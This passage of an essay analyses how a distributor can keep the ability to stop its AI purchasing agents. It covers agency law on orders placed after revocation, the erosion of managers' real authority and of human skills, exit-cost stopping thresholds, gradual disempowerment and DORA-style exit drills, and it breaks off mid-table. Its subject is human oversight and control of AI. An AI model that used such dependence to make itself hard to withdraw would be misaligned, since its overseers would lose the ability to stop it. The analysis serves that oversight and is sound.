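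Article 14 was also written for a single system. It doesn't mention sub-agents, credentials passed from one agent to another, or orders a supplier has already accepted. A regulator could read "system" to mean the whole group, and a developer would be wise to assume so, but the wording could also allow a stop button that halts only the orchestrator.

### Deals made after the authority ends

Neither law settles what happens to an order that arrives after the stop. Suppose the purchasing manager withdraws the orchestrator's authority at 11:05. At 11:20, a sub-agent's order for $4,500 of masks reaches a supplier that has filled similar orders every week for a year. Nobody has told the supplier about the withdrawal, so it ships the masks and sends an invoice.

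If the buyer had been a human employee, the distributor would probably have to pay. The law of agency distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives to the agent, from apparent authority, which depends on what the principal has led other people to believe. Withdrawing actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a widely used summary of American law, apparent authority lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised.

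In the English case of Summers v Solomon (1857), a jeweller regularly paid for stock that his shop manager ordered from a supplier. The manager left the job, collected more jewellery in the jeweller's name and disappeared with it. The jeweller had to pay because he had never told the supplier that the manager had left.

Software isn't a legal agent in this sense, because it isn't a person. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a court might instead ask whether the supplier could reasonably take the order as the distributor's own, often with the same result. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case was about wrong information, though, and courts have so far said little about AI agents whose authority someone has withdrawn.

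In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that acts agents carry out after losing their authority may still bind a government department, which will also have to show when it tried to stop them. They propose a public register of agents, with credentials that fail as soon as the principal revokes an agent's entry. Each outside party's software would check the credential before dealing with an agent. The system would also record how long agents kept acting after their legal authority ended. They list testing the design among the work still to do.

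The distributor can do much of this through its contracts. Technical revocation stops most new orders, but only notice protects the distributor from suppliers who accept an order that is still placed. Each supply contract could name an address for stop notices and specify that they take effect on arrival. It could also specify that an order without a valid credential is not an order from the distributor. A supplier that skipped the check would then have a weak claim to be paid. Without such a term, a supplier that has never had to check credentials could reasonably keep relying on the account name.

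Notice doesn't undo earlier contracts, so the distributor remains bound by the glove order, which the supplier accepted at 10.40 while the sub-agent's authority was intact. It may be able to reject the gloves as defective because of the recall, but that is a matter for the law of sale. The distributor also has less chance of recovering a loss than the jeweller, who could sue his former manager. A sub-agent has no money and can't be sued, so the distributor could claim only against the firm that supplied the software, and only as far as their contract allows.

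## How dependence makes withdrawal impractical

Good contracts give the distributor's purchasing manager a clear right to stop the agents, and a well-built gate lets her do it in seconds. Three years later she may still have that right and that gate, but the company may depend on the agents so much that stopping them is impractical.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows much more about the options than she does and wants roughly what she wants, she will usually approve his proposal, because anything she picked herself would probably be worse. He then has real authority, even though she still has the right to decide.

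In their model, the boss has a probability E of learning what each option is worth, and the subordinate has a probability e. If she learns it, she takes the option she prefers. If only he learns it, she approves his choice, so he effectively decides in (1 − E) × e of cases. Suppose the orchestrator is well informed about 90% of purchases. When the manager knows the suppliers well enough to judge 60% of purchases herself, the orchestrator effectively decides 36%. Once she can judge only 5%, it decides about 86%, even though she has the same right to refuse an order.

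She may have been sensible to stop studying the suppliers. Suppose the orchestrator's choice is worth, on average, 80% as much to the company as the best purchase. The company then gets about 89% of the possible benefit while she is well informed and 73% once she isn't, but she saves the time she spent on research. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both shift control towards the subordinate. They give the example of company directors, who usually have to approve the annual report if they take no interest in it until it arrives. A manager who first sees a $5 million contract on the day she has to sign it is in a similar position.

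The boss in this model can regain control by studying the options more closely. That gets harder as the distributor depends more on its agents, and even a well-informed manager may have nobody to carry out a different decision.

### How the alternatives disappear

Buyers who no longer place orders forget which suppliers deliver late and whom to contact about a recall. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to the "paradox of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Machines take over the routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases, but people need the routine work to stay skilled enough to handle those cases. Some people also stop wanting to do the work. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went without language models, some participants avoided tasks they had only ever done with a model's help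 and had little interest in learning them.

If agents do most of the purchasing, the distributor has little reason to replace a buyer who retires, and young people have little reason to train as buyers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment, because it can begin as soon as people expect AI to take over a job. Computer science may be an early case. Enrolment in four-year US programmes fell 8.1% in the 2025–26 academic year, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, though students may also have had other reasons.

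Rehiring the same number of buyers may not be enough, because the company will have rebuilt its processes around the agents' speed. Suppose it used to hold 30 days of stock and order weekly. With agents reordering all day, it can hold four days of stock and place 300 small orders a day. At 20 minutes each, placing them by hand would take 100 hours a day, or more than 12 full-time buyers. The company could return to large weekly orders, but it may have given up the warehouse space, and its stock will run out within four days of stopping the agents.

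New staff would also need to understand what the agents had been doing. If the agents make 300 edits a week to their notes, they will have made 46,800 in three years. Reading one a minute would take a person about 20 working weeks, and many notes would make sense only to someone who had followed the work. There is still only weak evidence that people lose track of AI's work in this way. Software developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they used AI. But they were reporting their own impressions, and they had asked for the code themselves, unlike new staff taking over from agents.

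Withdrawal becomes even harder when other companies connect to the system. A hospital might let its software order directly from the distributor's orchestrator and reassign the clerk who used to phone in orders. Stopping the orchestrator would then disrupt the hospital too, and the distributor couldn't restore the old arrangement by itself.

Even a short interruption is expensive when customers can switch to competitors. A hospital that can't get gloves will buy them elsewhere and may not come back. If the distributor lost 5% of its business for a year because of the stop, it would lose another $3.65 million in margin, most of it after work had resumed.

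### The stopping threshold

Suppose the manager suspects a fault that could cause $20 million of harm. Stopping the agents costs less than carrying on if the probability of the harm times $20 million exceeds the exit cost. The stopping threshold, the probability at which the two are equal, is the exit cost divided by the harm averted.

| | At first | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work the fallback can carry | 90% | 10% |
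| Time until the work is restored | 5 days | 60 days |
| Exit cost | 10% × $200,000 × 5 = $100,000 | 90% × $200,000 × 60 = $10.8 million |
| Stopping threshold | 0.5% | 54% |

If the manager puts the chance of a disaster at 20%, keeping the agents running has an expected cost of $4 million. In the early days she would stop them, because stopping costs only $100,000. Three years later, stopping costs $10.8 million, so on these figures she should accept the 20% risk. Stopping would make financial sense only if she thought the disaster more likely than not, and early evidence of a fault is rarely that strong.

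The effects of a weaker fallback and a longer restoration multiply, but either change alone leaves stopping fairly affordable. If the fallback could carry only 10% of the work but the company could still restore the work in five days, the exit cost would be $900,000 and the threshold 4.5%. If restoration took 60 days but the fallback could still carry 90% of the work, the figures would be $1.2 million and 6%.

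The most important assumption in the calculation is that stopping averts the whole harm. If half of it has already happened, or would happen anyway through orders that suppliers have accepted, the manager has to divide by $10 million instead. The early threshold rises to 1% and the later one to 108%, so stopping late would cost more than it saved even if she were certain of the fault.

It also assumes that the fallback handles the same share of the work until the last day. If the company recovered steadily from 10% to 100% over the 60 days, the exit cost would halve and the threshold would fall to 27%. But the table leaves out customers who never return. Adding the $3.65 million from lost customers to the $10.8 million raises the threshold to about 72%.

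The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts. If $15 million of the harm would fall on hospitals and patients, and the distributor would never have to pay for it, the distributor's own threshold is 2% at first and 216% later. By then, a manager who considered only the company's accounts would never stop the agents, although patients might badly want her to.

A pause costs much less than a full withdrawal. If engineers can find and repair the fault in a day, the company loses $180,000 even with the weak fallback, and the threshold is 0.9%. So a dependent company can still afford to pause the agents and investigate. The losses become a serious problem when the fault takes weeks to find, or when fixing it means doing without the agents.

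### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The best-known evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

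The fall is large enough to matter, but it could have other causes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, though the number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking or fully explain how they selected the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season or the mix of patients could have affected the result. The later group did contain more men, but that should have raised the rate, because doctors find adenomas more often in men.

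A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
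| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning the procedure, so practice could have hidden a loss, and some of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

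Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The habit of waiting for the software to point something out may wear off once the software is gone. If so, a company's staff might perform worst just after they stop using AI and then recover, which would make the first days the most dangerous.

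Neither study shows what happens to people who stop doing the work altogether. The doctors in both countries still performed colonoscopies by hand, and the software only highlighted parts of the image. The distributor's buyers, by contrast, would have made almost no purchases themselves for three years.

### Whether newcomers learn the skills at all

Studies of programming mostly test whether people learn a skill while using AI, which matters for the replacements the distributor would have to train. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 55 students who wrote code with or without AI. The AI group scored 89% on the assessment, compared with 69% for the other group, and finished one task in about half the time. But the AI group did worse on a quiz about the material, both immediately and two days later. By the second quiz, 41% of them couldn't recall any line of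 the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others.

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes two experiments that come closer to testing withdrawal. In a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, people who used AI for unfamiliar programming work scored 17% lower on a later skills test, and those who handed over the whole task learned least. Sankaranarayanan compared people who used AI without restriction with people who used it in a more structured way. The two groups were equally productive while building the software, but when they later had to maintain it without AI, the unrestricted group failed 77% of the time and the structured group 39%. How people use AI therefore seems to matter, as well as whether they use it.

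Performance can also drop as soon as the AI is gone. In an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems, some with an AI that was removed before the last three. Those who had used the AI solved 76% of the last three problems and skipped more of them, while those who never had it solved 89%. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. This comparison is weaker evidence because participants chose whether to ask for help, and those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often.

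A manager can't easily tell from everyday work which employees could take over from AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied 10,419 users of a programming practice site. Yao argues that people who produce the same work with AI can have very different skills, depending on whether the AI replaced their practice or added to it. Contests that ban AI seemed to separate the two kinds of user.

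These studies lasted between one session and a few months, apart from Yao's, which observed users without controlling how they used AI. They support the direction of the distributor's decline, but none shows that a fallback would drop from 90% to 10% in three years. Most of that drop would probably come from buyers leaving and processes changing.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy is a rare case of a whole country losing an AI service at once. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April.

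David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries when ChatGPT was blocked in Italy. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. But searches for ways around the block rose, as did the use of Tor, a network that can hide a user's location. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from people who regained access to ChatGPT, so it is weaker evidence than it seems of how well they managed without it.

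*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same researchers, found a more complicated result in data on more than 36,000 users. During the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The size of the initial drop reported in the earlier paper therefore looks uncertain.

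ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so few companies could have dismissed staff or rebuilt a department around it. Italy's experience shows that people can give up a new tool with little disruption, as the 0.5% threshold in the distributor's early days would suggest.

### Two withdrawals in 2026

By 2026, organisations had more to lose from withdrawing AI. On 27 February, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He told most agencies to stop immediately but gave those that used the models more deeply, such as the Defense Department, six months to phase them out.

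The difference between the two deadlines seems to reflect how much each department had to replace. Reuters reported within days that the State Department was moving its in-house chatbot to an OpenAI model. Staff could keep asking the same kinds of question, so the department needed to replace little besides the model. The Defense Department had Claude on classified networks, where a substitute needs security approval and has to work with software that contractors built around the original. A federal judge blocked the order in late March while Anthropic challenged it, so the six months is only the government's estimate of the time it needed, and this episode doesn't show how long a full replacement would have taken.

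A long phase-out also does little about an urgent danger. If a fault were equally likely to cause harm on any day of the next year, letting the agents work for another six months would leave about half the risk in place. The government could wait that long because its complaint was about the terms of use, but the distributor had to stop agents that were ordering recalled gloves much sooner.

Customers also lost access to a single Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, for about 18 days in 2026. Other developers' models were still available, so someone who used Fable 5 to draft documents or write code could switch the same day. A company that runs agents on a model has more to replace, because its instructions and tools may work differently with another one.

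If the distributor's agents had run on the suspended model, with a fallback that could carry 10% of the work and no substitute model, the 18-day suspension would have cost the company $3.24 million. If its engineers could have connected another model in one day, the interruption itself would have cost $180,000. But the new agents would have had no track record, and at 300 orders a day they would have needed nine days to collect the 2,700 clean orders that would justify letting them buy gloves unsupervised. Until then, people would have had to check every order. At three minutes each, that is 15 hours of work a day, which two people could do if the company still employed two who knew how to judge an order.

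Users could replace a chatbot within days and probably a model within an agent system in weeks, while the government allowed six months for its most deeply embedded uses. In each case, another company's AI could take over the work. Neither episode tested a return to human staff, which a company would need if it stopped trusting AI agents altogether.

### Gradual disempowerment and the case for easy exit

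Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies could lose control the way the distributor does, without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable. They observe that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Workers have received about 60% of US output for more than a century, and spend much of it on what they want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, which gives citizens some influence even where they can't vote. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them.

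If AI does most of the work, that source of influence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a firm that insists on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. People across a country could keep their formal authority to vote, own companies and sign decisions, but they would lose real authority as they increasingly relied on AI to tell them what the options were.

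Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would protect people's economic position, because companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments. A state that supported its citizens out of AI profits would also depend on them less for taxes. They think people's loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible" and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how fast this would happen.

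Someone who trusts markets more could argue that exit will stay cheap, because several developers sell models that do similar work and customers who fear being trapped will prefer suppliers that make it easy to leave. If enough companies wanted a human fallback, an outsourcing firm could employ experienced buyers and rent them out in emergencies, so each company wouldn't need to keep its own buying department. Suppose such a firm could raise the distributor's fallback from 10% to 90% after five days. Before the firm's fees, a 60-day restoration would then cost $900,000 for the first five days and $1.1 million for the other 55, and the threshold would fall from 54% to 10%.

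In 2026 the State Department found another supplier within days, which partly supports this reply. The reply is much weaker when many companies have to stop at the same time. If 20 distributors use the same faulty model, all 20 will call the outsourcing firm on the same morning, and it will have enough buyers for one or two of them. Switching to another model doesn't help if that model makes the same mistake. Tomašev and colleagues warn that dependence on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure, which could lead to cascading failures and market crashes. The outsourcing firm will also have fewer experienced buyers to recruit if hardly any company still does the work by hand.

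Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out opposition. In their account, every feedback loop makes the problem worse, and society drifts towards disaster without serious resistance. Jedlička replies that people interpret a new technology, organise against it and change its course. California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act are the sort of resistance he has in mind, and the order against Anthropic shows that a government can act against a supplier it has been using.

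This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect people to act in time, because resistance is likely to grow after the harm becomes visible, when withdrawal may already be difficult. Jedlička himself counts lock-in among the social forces that will shape AI. He expects conflict and sudden changes of direction, which could also be dangerous.

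Collective action could reduce one part of the exit cost. If a regulator stopped every distributor's agents on the same day, hospitals would have no working competitor to move to, so most of the $3.65 million loss from departing customers would disappear. But all the distributors would be trying to hire the same few experienced buyers, and hospitals short of gloves would have nowhere else to order them.

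## Keeping withdrawal practicable

If every distributor would be trying to hire the same few buyers in an emergency, the purchasing manager has to keep her own alternatives ready while the agents are still working well. Suppose her fallback could handle 70% of the work and restore the rest within 20 days. The exit cost would then be 30% × $200,000 × 20, or $1.2 million, instead of $10.8 million. The stopping threshold for a $20 million harm would fall from 54% to 6%, so she could justify stopping the agents on a fairly weak suspicion.

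Financial firms in the EU already have a similar duty. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required them to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to leave without disrupting their business or harming clients, and must test their plans, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. DORA doesn't cover the distributor, and a bank can satisfy it by moving to another supplier without taking any work back from software. But its rules include most of the steps the manager needs, and supervisors have begun to publish how firms are coping.

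### Recording each grant, with an owner and an end date

The manager starts with a register of every grant of authority. Each entry lists what the agents may do, which outside systems accept their authority, which employee owns the grant, when it ends and who would take over the work. If the company has 40 grants and their owners spend 45 minutes on each one twice a year, maintaining the register takes 60 hours a year.

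That may be optimistic. DORA requires a similar register of contracts with technology suppliers, and *Résilience opérationnelle numérique* (2025), from the French banking and insurance supervisor ACPR, describes the first collection. About 84% of firms filed a register, but the European authorities could process only 39% of those, or about a third of all firms. The authorities had changed their validation rules during the filing period, so the figure doesn't show that the other firms had lost track of their contracts. It does suggest that a register will take firms longer than they plan.

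A register goes out of date when someone issues a credential without adding an entry, or when an owner leaves. The manager can check for both once a month by comparing the register with the list of working credentials and the staff list.

An end date on a grant is useful only if somebody has to decide whether to renew the grant. Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied ten subscription services and found that customers were much more likely to cancel when a replaced payment card forced them to renew actively. Many had apparently been paying for something they no longer wanted. If the distributor's software renewed every grant automatically, the company would probably also keep grants it no longer wanted.

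When a grant of authority comes up for renewal, its owner should have to state what the agents did with it and which parts they never used. Owners who renew every grant unchanged have probably stopped thinking about what they are renewing. If an owner forgets to renew a grant, hospital deliveries could stop, so grants should expire on a working morning, after a month's warning. After a grant expires, the agents can still draft orders for people to send.

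### Estimating the exit cost before granting more

A new grant of authority can raise the exit cost enough to cancel what it saves. Suppose the distributor wants its agents to take over returns and complaints, which would save $150,000 a year in salaries. The staff who would leave also know the suppliers, so the fallback would drop from 70% to 55% and restoration would take 30 days instead of 20. The exit cost would rise from $1.2 million to $2.7 million. If the company expects to withdraw the agents once every ten years, the extra $1.5 million averages $150,000 a year, the same amount it would save in salaries.

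European banks seem to have built up their dependence through many such decisions. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest of them, analysed their outsourcing as of the end of 2023 in *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025). Banks reported that 82% of the critical functions they had outsourced would be difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of these, 95% would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, so about 78% of the critical outsourced functions could not easily be moved or taken back. The data predate DORA, so they show the problem the law had to address but not whether it works. The ECB advises banks to consider how each new contract affects their total dependence.

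A useful estimate needs more than one total. The ECB's draft guidance on cloud services, as summarised in the law firm DLA Piper's *New ECB Guidelines on Outsourcing Cloud Services*, suggested that an exit plan include the main milestones, the tasks and skills needed, and the likely time and cost. For the distributor, this might take the manager and an engineer two days per grant. The people who would do the work should supply the times, because legal teams often finish early and leave operations staff with an unworkable timetable, according to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*.

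Growth makes the estimate too low. If the distributor's margin doubled to $400,000 a day, the exit cost would double too, even if the fallback stayed at 70%. A drill reveals the error when it takes longer or carries less work than estimated.

### Setting a floor for the fallback

The board can make the manager's 70% target a minimum, so that nobody may let the fallback drop below it without the board's agreement. If restoration takes 20 days, raising the fallback by ten percentage points reduces the exit cost by $400,000. Restoring the work about a week sooner has nearly the same effect, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper.

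The company could take ordering back from the agents without hiring enough people to match their 300 small orders a day. If 60 larger orders a day covered the products that earn 70% of the margin, they would take 20 hours a day at 20 minutes each. Three buyers could do that work for perhaps $240,000 a year. The company would also have to store more of these products, because the buyers would order them less often.

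Margin is a poor measure of what hospitals need, because a product that earns very little may keep a patient alive. The floor should therefore also require the buyers to handle every urgent hospital order. The $1.2 million also excludes losses from customers who never come back. Losing 1% of the business for a year would add $730,000 and raise the threshold to nearly 10%.

The floor weakens as buyers retire or move to other work. The number of buyers on the payroll may not show this, so the manager should count how many have placed orders by hand in the past 90 days. US airlines apply a similar rule to pilots, who must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

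### Keeping the work usable by people

Pilots also show which skills need the most practice. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even though many seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The study was small, and all the pilots had learned to fly with less automation.

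If buying is similar, the distributor's staff will remember how to fill in an order form but may lose the ability to judge a supplier. They should choose the supplier, quantity and delivery date for some real purchases, instead of just entering orders that the agents have prepared. Handling 10% of the orders this way would take the three buyers about ten hours a day between them, which they could manage alongside their approvals.

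This practice is easy to drop when the company is busy. The US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to encourage manual flying, but three years later the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency couldn't tell how often pilots did so. The distributor should therefore count the orders that buyers handle from start to finish.

The agents' records also need regular checks. Reid and colleagues warn that messages between agents can change over time until people can't follow them. Each week, the manager could give a buyer five half-finished orders and ask her to complete them using only the agents' records. If this takes 20 minutes in January and an hour in June, the records are becoming harder to use, and someone should simplify them before the backlog grows. The test takes a few hours and may also reveal missing information, such as a supplier contact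 that exists only in an agent's notes.

The agents' supplier may hold some of the records. DORA requires contracts to provide for returning a firm's data in an easily accessible format when the contract ends. The distributor could ask for the same provision and download the data once a quarter to check that it opens.

### Keeping a second supplier or an earlier version ready

A second AI supplier can shorten restoration, but only if the company has tried it beforehand. Suppose the distributor sends 5% of its glove orders through a different model and has people check them. At 15 orders a day and three minutes each, checking takes 45 minutes a day. After 180 days without errors, the second model will have the 2,700 clean orders it needs to buy gloves unsupervised. The distributor then wouldn't have to build that record during an emergency.

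The two suppliers may still fail together. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud service they share, that rises to about 44 hours. DORA makes firms consider whether their suppliers are "closely connected" before signing a contract. The ECB found that contracts had four subcontractors on average, so a shared dependency could easily be several companies away.

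The distributor should ask each supplier which model and cloud it uses, and ask again at every renewal, because two suppliers with different names may be selling the same model. Even a different model may make the same mistakes, so a second supplier can't replace the human fallback.

An earlier version of the current model is cheaper to keep and already has a track record, but it may have the same fault, and the developer may retire it. A retirement notice is therefore a sign that restoration will soon take longer.

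Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* recommends being able to change models in case the AI Kill Switch Act passes. The distributor could also lose its model for commercial or technical reasons, so the advice applies even if the bill fails.

### Whether written exit plans work

Evidence from finance suggests that firms write plans faster than they become able to carry them out. ACPR's *Webinaire DORA* (2026) describes a survey in which only 25% of French banking firms rated themselves fully compliant on outsourcing risk for the end of 2025, up from 4% at the start of the year. This was the lowest share among DORA's four main areas, compared with 55% for incident reporting. Negotiating with suppliers was among the firms' main difficulties. Some of these self-ratings may have been forecasts.

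EY's *Ready for the next DORA audit?* reports that inspectors also found practice often lagging behind policy, and that several firms had adjusted documents shortly before an inspection. KPMG's 2026 survey, *DORA implementation in practice*, found that firms had formal testing programmes but didn't test often or intensively enough. Both consultancies sell help with these problems, but the French figures broadly support their findings.

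These findings are about preparation, so they don't show whether a firm with a tested plan spends less to leave its supplier than a firm without one. They are still a reason for the distributor not to treat a well-written plan as evidence that its buyers could take over.

### Rehearsing, and what it costs

In a drill, the manager closes the gate and the buyers run purchasing for two days. If they handle 70% of the work, the company loses 30% of its margin for those days, or $120,000. Four drills a year cost $480,000, about 0.7% of its annual margin.

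Whether this cost is worth paying depends on how often she has reason to stop the agents and how strong her suspicion is. The table compares the weak fallback, which has an exit cost of $10.8 million, to the maintained one, assuming she takes the cheaper course each time.

| Chance of a $20 million harm | Average loss with the weak fallback | Average loss with the maintained fallback | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
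| 5% | $1 million (she carries on) | $1 million (she carries on) | None |
| 20% | $4 million (she carries on) | $1.2 million (she stops) | $2.8 million |
| 60% | $10.8 million (she stops) | $1.2 million (she stops) | $9.6 million |

Assuming the fallback works only because of the drills, they pay for themselves if a 20% suspicion arises at least once every six years, or a 60% suspicion at least once every 20. Including the three buyers' salaries in the cost shortens these periods to about four and 13 years.

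Nobody knows how often agent groups will cause such alarms. The nearest figures come from finance, where firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* reports that almost a third involved third-party failures. At that rate, a firm would have roughly one third-party incident every 17 years, which would justify the drills and salaries only if most incidents were serious enough to make even a dependent company stop. But the average includes many small firms, and agents that spend money may well fail more often than ordinary software.

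The case also depends on how much harm is possible. If the worst plausible fault would cost $1 million, a full withdrawal would cost more than the fault, and the distributor should spend on limits and short pauses instead. If the fault would cost $20 million and hospitals depend on the deliveries, some rehearsal seems justified. The company could start with drills on a quarter of its products for about $120,000 a year, although these wouldn't show whether the buyers could handle all the products at once.

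An announced drill will overstate how ready staff are, because those who know the date can postpone holidays, order extra stock and clear the backlog. Casner and colleagues found a similar effect in 2013, when they tested airline pilots on emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well when emergencies arose as they had in training, but less well and less consistently when they came as a surprise.

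DORA addresses this problem for cyberattacks by requiring firms that supervisors select to undergo simulated attacks on live systems at least every three years. MyBusinessFuture reports that the defending staff don't know about the test. In Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), an official familiar with Denmark's earlier voluntary tests says they provide insights traditional testing can't. This is an official's opinion, and the tests examine defences rather than exits, but the reason for using live systems applies to both.

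The distributor's buyers should know that drills happen but not when. A senior colleague who knows the date should be able to end the drill if a hospital is at risk, and the agents should stay ready to resume. Some failures, such as tired staff and growing backlogs, take longer than two days to appear. One eight-day drill would reveal them and cost the same as four two-day drills, but the company would then test itself only once a year. Neither length covers the 20 days that restoration takes, so the engineers also need to time individual stages, such as connecting the second model.

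Drills become less useful as people learn to expect them. If they always fall on a quiet Tuesday, or if the senior colleague always exempts the hardest orders, the buyers' results will improve even though their skills haven't.

### Cutting authority back after a failed test

Suppose the next drill shows that the buyers can carry only 50% of the work, and the timed stages add up to 30 days. The exit cost is then $3 million and the threshold is 15%. The manager should stop granting new authority that day and give part of the work, such as equipment orders, back to the buyers until a repeat drill meets the floor. The company loses whatever the agents were saving on that work, but the buyers get practice that helps them meet the floor.

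The company should agree on this response before the drill, because lowering the floor to 50% will look much easier afterwards. The company could let someone outside purchasing grant an exception for 60 days. If that person grants a second one for the same failure, the company is no longer enforcing the floor.

### Whether revocable authority discourages investment

The strongest objection to keeping authority revocable is that people won't invest in an arrangement that someone else can end at any moment. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy examined this problem in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). A boss who delegates a decision can always take it back, so her delegation is a promise not to interfere. If her subordinate expects her to overrule him, he has less reason to look for good projects. She can make the promise believable if his future effort is worth more to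 her than overruling him today.

The manager's power to stop an agent may discourage the companies and people around it, even though it won't discourage the agent. For example, a software firm may refuse to adapt its agents to the distributor's catalogue, and a hospital may not connect its ordering system.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model a related case, in which an online platform can block the AI agents that customers use in their accounts. Once a customer and the agent's developer have spent money adapting to the platform, it can threaten to exclude the agent and demand a share of the gains. The customer and developer invest too little because they expect this. Zhang and Xu propose protecting agents that meet verifiable standards while letting the platform refuse the rest. Their simulations use assumed values, and the veto in their model belongs to the platform, not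 the customer. They also require that the customer can always revoke the agent's authority, so their argument supports protecting agents from arbitrary exclusion by others, but not from revocation by the customer.

The distributor can protect investors and still keep its power to withdraw. Suppose a software firm would have to spend $300,000 adapting its agents and would receive $600,000 from the contract. If it sees a 60% chance that the distributor will withdraw before paying anything, it expects to receive $240,000, less than it would spend, so it declines. If the distributor promises $150,000 in compensation for early withdrawal, the firm expects $330,000 and goes ahead. The promise raises the exit cost to $1.35 million and the threshold to 6.75%, which seems reasonable. Much larger payments would again make it hard for the manager to withdraw.

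Notice periods should apply to ending the contract, not to stopping the agents. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. That works when a bank changes suppliers for commercial reasons, but not when it needs to stop urgently. The distributor could instead stop the agents at once, pay the supplier's fees for 90 days, and require it to help hand over the work.

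Partial withdrawal also limits the loss. If the fault affects only equipment orders, the manager can take back authority over those and leave the agents buying consumables, so the supplier keeps most of its income. She should put her reasons in writing, because suppliers will trust the arrangement more if she has a record of stopping agents only for good cause.

Even with these terms, revocable authority will discourage some investments, and the company shouldn't want to prevent that in every case. Some of those projects would have made the agents harder to remove, for example by connecting them to a supplier's system in a way no other software could use.

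### The acceptance test

The manager can check five figures before the distributor gives its agents more authority and after every drill. The pass marks below fit this company's margin and a possible harm of $20 million.

| Measurement | Pass mark | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
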